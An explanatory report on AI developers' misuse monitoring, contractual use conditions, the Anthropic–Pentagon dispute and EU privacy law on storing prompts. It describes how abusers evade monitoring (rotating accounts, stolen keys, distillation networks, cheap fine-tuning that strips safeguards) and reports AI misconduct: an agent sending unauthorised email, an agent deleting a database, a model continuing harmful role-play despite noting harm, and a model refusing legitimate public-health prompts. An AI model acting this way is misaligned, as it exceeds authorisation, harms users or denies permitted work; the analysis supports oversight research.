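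Suppose that half of the 10,000 false flags fall on 1,000 such companies. About half of each company's conversations are then flagged, and about 945 of the companies have at least three flags. The developer has 945 innocent accounts to investigate alongside the ten harmful ones, and the share of real cases falls back to about 1 percent. The developer can exempt companies it has already checked, but criminals may then pose as security companies or steal their API keys.

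Classifiers also repeatedly miss content they should flag. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues used another model's ratings as the correct answers, so some of the apparent misses may come from errors in those ratings. A missed flag does not mean that Claude gave a harmful answer, since it may have refused.

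### Connecting accounts that belong together

If the 100 harmful conversations come from 100 accounts instead of ten, no harmful account has more than one flag, so a rule that requires three flags misses them all. For the rule to catch them, the developer first has to work out which accounts belong to the same person or group.

Clues that link accounts may include shared payment details, network addresses, registration dates and working hours. These come from account records and usage metadata, so a developer can look for some links even when it stores no prompts. Stored text can reveal others. Anthropic found an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Each batch his software requested consisted of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. This repeated format is far more distinctive than the subject of any one story.

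Larger networks of accounts can be very hard to stop. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's own models on them, a process called distillation. It observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, far below the limit on even Anthropic's lowest paid tier. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Javadi and colleagues anticipated this kind of coordinated attack. However, Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and independent investigators would need to confirm the attribution.

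Stolen keys cause the opposite problem, because two unrelated users appear under one account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker spent a month attacking European political parties and media organisations with keys that other people had accidentally exposed. His software rotated among the keys to blend his requests with those of their legitimate owners.

Linking accounts can also create false alarms. Students at a university may share a network address, and thousands of strangers may copy the same prompt from a popular tutorial. If a developer wrongly treats 1,000 innocent accounts as one group, their 10,000 conversations will produce about ten false flags at the error rate in the earlier example. With a threshold of three flags, the developer would wrongly classify all 1,000 accounts as harmful. The developer therefore has to raise the threshold for larger groups, which allows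 a large harmful network to draw more flags before it is caught.

### What human reviewers add

A person can recognise a Dungeons & Dragons battle in seconds, but harder cases depend on context, such as whether an account has asked related questions before or whether the customer is really a security company. Reviewers therefore need the account's history and the full text, often from several sessions. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's clusters alone, and designated staff review suspicious conversations before deciding what to do.

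Review is slow. If each alarm takes five minutes, reviewing the 10,095 alarms in the example would take about 840 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour days. Reviewers also cannot catch what the classifiers miss, because they see only the flagged conversations. Even after reading a conversation, they may be unable to tell what the user intends to do with an answer.

Contracts can remove this layer for some customers. Google Cloud's exemption for customers with master agreements also applies to its ordinary models, where by default it covers prompt logging as well as human review. Large organisations with negotiated contracts may well be less likely to commit fraud, but their size also means that a stolen key or a malfunctioning assistant could do more damage. If a classifier flags such a customer, Google may have to ask the customer what happened.

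### When the agent causes the problem

An agent is a model that can take actions through software tools, such as searching files, running programs or sending emails. It may exceed its instructions even when everyone using it is honest. Suppose the bank lets its loan assistant look up records, and a loan officer asks it to check an applicant's income. The assistant finds an inconsistency and emails the applicant's employer to ask about it. The email may be polite and accurate, and a classifier that looks for fraud or malware would not detect the problem, which is that nobody authorised the assistant to send it.

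To detect this, monitoring software needs the agent's instructions, the actions it requested and, ideally, the results. It has to compare what the agent did with what the agent was allowed to do. A developer may see the request to send the email, because the model produces it, but only the bank knows its own rules and whether the email went out. If several agents share a task, each may have a separate session, and the developer has to combine the sessions to see the whole task.

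Developers can also look for signs of misuse or malfunction in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In a few of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. Software that checked the reasoning as well as the reply could have flagged those exchanges.

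Developers also look for unanticipated failures. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. This method can reveal common failures, but rare ones, such as an agent deleting one company's database, are hard to find.

An honest bank whose model malfunctions has no reason to use false names or rotate between accounts, so these signs of criminal misuse don't help the developer detect the problem. The bank does have a reason to report it, and can often see damage that the developer cannot. However, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that organisations reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes, which were less comprehensive than the compulsory systems in other industries. It also mentioned a possible compromise between monitoring and privacy,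 which is to monitor usage only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

A wrong answer is even harder to detect from outside. If the assistant misreads a salary, its reply looks like any other. To notice the error, the developer would need the correct figure, which is in the bank's files.

### What developers have caught, and how late

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases, including a probable employment scam from Cambodia and covert influence campaigns possibly linked to Russia and Iran. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in August 2025, described large-scale extortion using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills.

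In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks with little human involvement. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Claude Code performed up to 90 percent of the tactical steps, but notes that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic says that by September 2026, actors ranging from state services to lone individuals were working the same way.

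Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of these accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show how much an operation could achieve before the company stopped it.

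| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station |
| About 70 fake news sites run by an advertising company | Its investigations into influence operations in the region | At least 8,913 articles, most with little audience |
| Four accounts producing material for Russian state media | Internal detections | Publication and broadcast by several outlets |
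| Fake political news in Bangladesh | Internal investigations | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories |

Anthropic describes its action against the fake news sites as early because they had not yet built a real audience. But the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic disrupted them at least 11 weeks after that sign of coordination, since its report covers operations disrupted from December onwards. One of the Russian media accounts had amplified false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election on 28 September, and Anthropic acted after the vote.

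Influence campaigns take time to find an audience, and Anthropic may see the material before anyone publishes it. Hacking can be much faster. One group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion, the same group used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks. Analysing stored traffic the next day could have ended the use of that key sooner, but would have come too late to prevent the three-hour takeover.

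A developer may also see only part of an operation. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Even a developer that perfectly detected misuse across sessions would miss the steps carried out on other companies' models, unless the companies shared information.

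These reports are good evidence that monitoring can find serious misuse, including misuse that no single conversation reveals. Outsiders have corroborated parts of them. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation, and Microsoft separately described a method that Russian spies used against hotel guests in another Anthropic case. But the developers choose which cases to publish, and they cannot count the ones they missed, so the 832 banned accounts could belong to most of the hackers using Claude or to a small minority.

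Developers could roughly estimate how many operations go undetected by comparing independent sources of detection. Suppose a developer's own systems find 80 operations in a year, outside investigators find 20, and ten appear on both lists. The developer's systems have found half of the operations that outsiders discovered. If they also found half of all operations, the total would be 160, and nobody would have detected 70 of them. The real number would probably be higher, because conspicuous operations are easier for both groups to find.

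## Use conditions in contracts: what they require and whether they bind

The argument's third premise is that contract and law let the developer inspect its records and intervene. Privacy law may restrict what the developer can inspect, but the contract determines what the customer has agreed to and what the developer may do if the customer breaches it.

### Six kinds of condition

Bans on particular uses are the most familiar kind of use condition. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all banned harassment, impersonation and help with illegal activity (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024). Most developers also forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. Large customers may negotiate their own lists of forbidden uses. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the US Department of War (the Trump administration's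 name for the Department of Defense) allowed offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Other conditions require the customer to take precautions. In high-risk fields, Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 required that a qualified professional first review advice and decisions that affect people. Under a clause like this, a loan officer would have to check the assistant's assessment before the bank rejected an applicant.

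A developer usually has no negotiated contract with its customers' end users, so it may require customers to pass its terms on to them. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to preserve the system's ability to label generated content. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed this ability.

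Some conditions depend on who the customer is. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms based in countries where it does not sell, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not cover intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which need a separate agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

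A right to audit lets the developer check compliance. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement lets it do something similar by running its own classifiers to verify that the military respects its limits. A full audit would also let the developer inspect the customer's own records. Without one, Anthropic could not tell whether the bank's loan officers review the assistant's work.

Finally, a developer can reserve the right to suspend or end the service. OpenAI says it could terminate the Pentagon agreement if the government broke its terms. In January 2024, it banned a much smaller customer that had built a bot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

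### Blocking a use or suing over it

A developer can enforce some of these conditions through the service itself. For others, it needs the customer's cooperation or a court.

| Condition | What the developer of a hosted model can do itself | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Block requests that reveal the use | Recognise a harmful use that looks ordinary |
| Required safeguards | Remind the user of them | Confirm that a person reviewed the answer |
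| Terms for end users | Cut off the customer's account | Identify and pursue one end user |
| Country and ownership limits | Refuse accounts and block network addresses | Discover an owner who hides behind another company |
| Audit | Search any logs it holds | Inspect the customer's files |
| Suspension | Disable the customer's key | Recover money for harm already done |

Developers do not always use the technical means they have to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice, which their developers' terms restricted. Technical limits can also be easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which retraining ChatGPT through OpenAI's own customisation service removed its safeguards for less than a dollar.

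### Why the terms may be a mirage

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that US courts would enforce many of these conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A software licence gets much of its force from copyright. If someone copies the software in breach of the licence's conditions, the owner can sue for infringement.
2. Developers probably have no copyright in their models' answers. US copyright requires a human author, and most developers disclaim ownership of the answers or assign it to the user.
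3. They probably have none in the weights either. An automated process sets the individual numbers, and copyright does not protect purely functional methods.
4. Developers must therefore rely mainly on contracts, but federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a contract claim that tries to recreate copyright.
5. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it.
6. Other laws are unlikely to fill the gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), for example, the Supreme Court held that people who have lawful access to a computer do not violate the federal hacking statute merely by misusing that access.

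One objection to the third premise is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. A developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But it seldom owns that data, and arguing that the weights contain copies of it would help the writers who are suing AI companies. These are good reasons to doubt that copyright protects weights, but that conclusion is a prediction of what courts would decide.

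Courts disagree about the fourth premise. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court allowed a company to enforce a ban on commercial use of its database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, while a copyright binds everyone. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, so the court would not let it use a contract to control copying.

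The bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable under the reasoning in the Genius case, because they too restrict the copying of text that the developer doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley think bans on malware or impersonation are more likely to be enforceable, because they concern public safety or privacy more than copying.

They also doubt that developers would sue. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Many developers had trained their models on text taken from other companies' websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, so they may not want a precedent that makes such terms easier to enforce. Developers also have a stronger commercial reason to sue a competitor than to sue a user who harasses strangers.

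### Which parts apply to hosted models

The copyright premises matter much less for hosted models, because the customer never receives the weights and the developer doesn't need a copyright to stop answering requests. Henderson and Lemley accept that OpenAI can refuse anyone access to ChatGPT.

Negotiated business contracts are stronger than mass-market terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge held that copyright law overrode the terms that the social network X used to stop a company from copying public posts. But he expressly distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A bank's negotiated agreement with an AI provider is the second kind. The bank also promises to pay, which makes some courts less likely to find that copyright law overrides the contract.

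If a customer publishes Claude's answers and another company trains a model on them, Anthropic has no contract with that company and so can't enforce its use conditions against it. A developer may also struggle to recover much money from a customer that breaks its terms, because the victims of fraud or harassment suffer most of the loss. For hosted models, cutting off access is therefore usually more useful than threatening to sue.

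A developer cannot cut off access to weights that a user has already downloaded, so all six premises matter. After Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, the company sent copyright notices to have unofficial copies removed. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

### Licences for open-weight models

A behavioural-use licence lets people download and modify a model but forbids certain uses. The licences below, from 2022 to 2024, differ most in their rules on training other models.

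| Licence | Limits on use | Training other models |
|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022), used for Stable Diffusion | Bans medical advice, among other uses | Allowed, but a model derived from the original must carry the same limits on use |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Bans harassment and unlicensed professional practice, among other uses | Prohibits using its outputs to improve other language models |
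| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Keeps an acceptable use policy | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | Has an acceptable use policy | Prohibits using its outputs to build or improve other foundational generative models |

To bind third parties, OpenRAIL-M requires everyone who redistributes the model to pass on the licence's use restrictions. This works only if each person in the chain complies, and Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to anything, and if copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer has no other obvious claim against that person.

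Henderson and Lemley consider sexual images made without the subject's consent a perfect test case. Almost all licences for open image models prohibit such images, and people have made them anyway, but Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuit by a developer. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The city relied on California's business law, so it didn't need the licence to be valid.

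Some developers attach no conditions on use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The hardest test of use conditions so far involved the Pentagon, a customer with the power to punish its supplier, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. That July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

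In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Anthropic's reasons. The company believed that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

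On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that this threat, which implied Anthropic was essential to national security, contradicted designating it as a danger.

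Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to block the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

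In her full decision on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The statute in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not describe Anthropic. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, despite Anthropic's victory over the broader restrictions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon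 supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options.

The cases concerned what the government may do to a supplier that insists on use conditions like Anthropic's. Neither ruling depended on whether those conditions were enforceable.

### What Anthropic could see or stop

The Pentagon based its case for the designation on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors.

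In unrebutted evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic said that it cannot read prompts, alter a model or shut it down after delivering the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. To change Claude, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use. Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. Judge Lin concluded that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", and the government backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

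The Pentagon could therefore have broken either ban without Anthropic knowing. To find out, Anthropic would have needed information from an official, a contractor or a journalist, much as Microsoft needed The Guardian's reporting on the Israeli military.

The appeals court focused on what Anthropic could do before delivery. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract "through model training", they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

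The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. A developer can lose all control over a model on delivery and still have influenced, through training, what it will refuse to do. But training is a crude way to enforce a contract. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Claude could also comply with a request that the contract prohibits. If an analyst asks it to match phone numbers with locations, it may not be able to tell from the request whether the owners are Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

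### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It announced three limits: its models were not to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

OpenAI argues that it can enforce these limits better than Anthropic could because the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models only in the cloud. The company keeps control of the safeguards, runs and updates classifiers, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow.

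If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, it improves on a contract that gives the developer no view of how its model is used. Classifiers could flag a request to track someone, and cleared staff could ask about it. However, OpenAI does not explain who sees the classifiers' results, or whether staff can stop a disputed use before the dispute is settled. A cloud model could also select targets and send instructions to a weapon over a network, so keeping the model off the weapon itself does not rule out every autonomous use.

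The contract restricts less than OpenAI's summary suggests. OpenAI says its technology may not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes will not weaken it. But in the clauses OpenAI published, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a version date. Other passages refer simply to "applicable law".

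The surveillance clause was also weaker at first. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an additional clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He had an interest in criticising a competitor that had just won the work, and OpenAI has as much interest in praising its own terms. No independent inspector has publicly confirmed that OpenAI's controls work on classified networks.

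OpenAI's final remedy is to end the contract, but after what happened to Anthropic, it would have to expect the government to retaliate. In the earlier calculation of when cutting off a customer is worthwhile, retaliation adds to the developer's losses from acting, even when its suspicion is correct.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because voters can hold officials accountable but cannot remove a company's executives.

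This is a serious objection, especially if a supplier claims the right to interpret its terms during an operation. Michael alleged that in December 2025 Anthropic told the Pentagon to call it for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans. Commanders could hardly depend on a system that required such calls. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

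Defenders of Anthropic can reply that a condition of sale does not give the seller a veto when the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another. The Pentagon had worked with the two bans for some time and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, objected that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

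The reply is convincing for limits that both sides accept before work begins, if the customer has time to replace the supplier should they later disagree. It is weaker if only one company can do the job. It also doesn't show that companies are best placed to decide what the military may do. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. A statute on surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, whereas Anthropic's conditions stop applying once the Pentagon switches to another supplier.

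## What customer data rights and privacy law allow

A customer can agree by contract to let a developer store its prompts, but it cannot waive the rights of the patients, borrowers and employees whose details they contain. The main law protecting these people in the European Union is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers almost any commercial use of information about an identifiable person. Doctors, banks and lawyers also have older duties of confidentiality. Other laws instead require companies to keep records or report what they find.

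### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When the bank's loan officer sends an income statement to Claude, the bank is the controller, because it chose to assess the loan and to use a model to do it. The company that runs the model for the bank is normally its processor.

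A processor works under the controller's legal justification. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in his guide *Controllers and Processors*, likens a processor to the controller's outsourced back office and explains that the law gives "privileged treatment" to disclosures made to a processor. If the developer were a second controller, the bank would need a legal basis for handing over the statement, and the developer would need its own legal basis for using it.

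Developers' standard contracts give them the role with fewer legal duties. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) names the customer as controller and Anthropic as processor, and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) does much the same. However, under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), roles depend on what each company actually does, so the contract alone does not settle them. The board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and its guidance carries weight but does not bind courts. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that sets its own purposes and means breaks the law, may face sanctions, and is treated as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing firm that runs advertisements for a client and then uses the client's customer database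 to build its own business.

It is debatable whether a developer that searches prompts for misuse has done the same thing. Anthropic can argue that security is part of what the customer buys. Its addendum lists "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity of the Services" as part of the processing, and a bank would want to know that someone had stolen its key. The EDPB also accepts that a processor may offer a standard service, provided the customer makes the final decision to approve its essential features.

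But those essential features include how long to keep the data and who may see it, and the EDPB says the controller must decide both. In one of its examples, a municipality buys a standard cloud service for its schools and must make sure that the provider follows the municipality's own instructions on storage periods, even if the standard service offers different ones. If a model has a 30-day minimum retention period, a customer cannot instruct the developer to delete prompts after one day. The developer also keeps the prompts partly for its own purposes. When Anthropic introduced the minimum in June 2026, it said it wanted to find espionage, extortion and repeated attempts to defeat its safeguards, most of which threaten people other than the customer whose prompts it stores.

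Anthropic could reply that nobody has to use that model, so a customer who chooses it in effect gives the instruction. This is a fair answer when the developer looks for misuse of the customer's own account, but a weaker one when the developer compares many customers' traffic to protect the public. Anthropic's addendum promises not to combine one customer's personal data with data from others, except where privacy law permits it. EU courts have not yet decided how much monitoring such an implied instruction covers.

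A developer could avoid the argument by declaring itself a controller for safety monitoring and a processor for everything else. The EDPB accepts that one company can hold both roles for different operations. The developer would then have to pass all the GDPR's tests for controllers without relying on its customer's justification.

### A hospital's letters, stored for 30 days

Suppose doctors at a German hospital use Claude to draft 400 discharge letters a day. Each prompt contains a patient's name, diagnosis and treatment. The hospital buys one of Anthropic's most capable models directly from Anthropic, on the terms in the company's June 2026 *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Anthropic stores everything for 30 days, so it holds about 12,000 letters at any time. Its automated systems search them, and its reviewers may open flagged ones.

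Drafting the letters is the easier part to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing health data and other "special categories", such as data on religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The hospital can rely on the exception for medical care by people bound to secrecy, and Anthropic can work under it as the hospital's processor.

The standard contracts fit this use badly, though. Anthropic's addendum lists the special categories it covers as "None". OpenAI's states that no sensitive data is intended for transfer unless a user includes it unexpectedly. The hospital would include sensitive data in every prompt, so it should negotiate a contract that describes the data it sends.

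The hospital then has to justify the 30 days of storage. It could adopt misuse detection as its own purpose and instruct Anthropic to keep the letters for that reason, since a thief with its key could run up a bill or read patient files. Because the hospital handles health data on a large scale, it would also have to assess the risks to patients in writing before it started. Anthropic promises to help with such assessments.

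If a regulator decided that Anthropic was searching the letters for its own purposes, Anthropic would need a legal basis. Asking patients for consent is impractical, since they must be free to refuse and some arrive unconscious. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that the company have a lawful and genuine interest, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the interests of the people concerned not outweigh it.

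Preventing misuse probably meets the first part of the GDPR's legitimate interests test, which is having a legitimate interest. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police with crimes unrelated to its business. Anthropic would answer that crimes committed with Claude are closely related to its business.

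Necessity is harder to show, because the GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. Anthropic has a good reason to keep text, since some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but it has much less reason to keep patients' names. The hospital could replace the names with codes before sending the prompt and restore them in the finished letter. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But a letter that mentions a rare disease, a small village and a date of admission would probably still identify the patient.

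Anthropic's limits on human review count in its favour in the balancing test for legitimate interests, since reviewers cannot copy or download conversations and deletion is automatic. But the patients told their doctor something in confidence and do not know that an American AI company may read it, so the test could go either way. A hospital run by a public authority would need another legal basis for passing the letters to a second controller, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

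The GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, but it sets no maximum number of days. Thirty days is defensible for connecting related sessions, but the longer periods allowed as exceptions are harder to defend. If classifiers wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the letters, they would flag 12 every 30 days. If Anthropic kept each of these for the full two years its policies allow, it would hold about 290 wrongly flagged patients' letters at any time. The developer has little reason to keep a letter once a reviewer has cleared it. Slack's app directory listing, *Claude*, gives a limit of seven years for the safety scores attached to flagged prompts.

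Even if Anthropic passed all these tests, it would still face Article 9's ban on using health data, which has no exception for legitimate interests. The exception for medical care does not cover a search for hackers. Another exception allows processing in the "substantial public interest", but only on the basis of an EU or national law that includes safeguards for the people affected. It would not matter that Anthropic was looking for malware rather than diagnoses. In the Meta case, the Court held that a dataset collected as a whole falls under the ban if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. If Anthropic is a controller, its case for storing the hospital's letters most likely fails because of this ban.

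Finally, the letters may leave the EU. According to the Slack listing, Anthropic processes customers' data only in the United States by default. The GDPR permits such transfers if the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately, or if the parties sign standard clauses that the Commission has approved. Both developers' contracts provide for those clauses. Since 2023, an adequacy decision has also covered American companies that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025.

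German health law is stricter. Section 393 of Book V of the Social Code lets hospitals process health data in a cloud outside Europe only if an adequacy decision applies. The provider must also have an establishment in Germany, and the cloud service needs a security attestation. Standard contractual clauses alone would not be enough for the letters.

Local processing can keep customer data within a country's borders. Mint (2026) reported that OpenAI began offering it in India in November 2026 for one model, GPT-6 Luna, after some Indian businesses had delayed important uses because they needed their data to stay in the country. But local processing does not determine who may read the data. European regulators also treat remote access as a transfer, such as when staff in California can open a document stored in Frankfurt.

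The GDPR contains no general ban on storing business prompts and doesn't protect trade secrets as such. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated the GDPR. A manufacturer that sends Claude engineering drawings has few of the problems a hospital faces. A hospital can lawfully let Anthropic store its data only if it treats Anthropic as a processor, adopts the purpose of the storage as its own and can justify the storage period. It could also choose a model available under zero data retention, or keep the logs itself under the arrangement described in Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic began rolling out that arrangement in November 2026.

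### Secrecy in hospitals, banks and law firms

A doctor who reveals a patient's secret in Germany can go to prison for up to a year under section 203 of the Criminal Code. Since 2017, the section has allowed doctors to share secrets with outside service providers, but only as much as using the service requires. The doctor must make sure the provider is bound to secrecy, and the provider's staff are themselves criminally liable if they reveal a secret. The hospital could argue that it needs to share the letters with Anthropic because the model is not available without storage. It would be harder to argue that a reviewer needs to read a letter to protect another company from hackers.

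American health privacy law leaves more to the contract. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a hospital to sign a "business associate agreement" with any contractor that handles patient information, and the agreement may let the contractor use that information for its own management and administration. Developers set different terms under this law. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* allows hospitals to use the models that require 30-day storage, but only through specially configured services. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* bars patient information from any part of its API that is not eligible for zero retention. HIPAA therefore does not seem to rule out storage for safety purposes, although a hospital's agreement might.

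Banking secrecy varies even more. In Switzerland, breaching it intentionally is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, whereas German banks' duty of secrecy comes mainly from their contracts with customers. American banks may share customers' data with service providers that accept limits on its use, but they must not reveal that they have reported someone to the authorities for suspicious transactions. A prompt that asks Claude to draft such a report is therefore more sensitive than one that contains an applicant's income statement, even if a classifier rates both as equally harmless.

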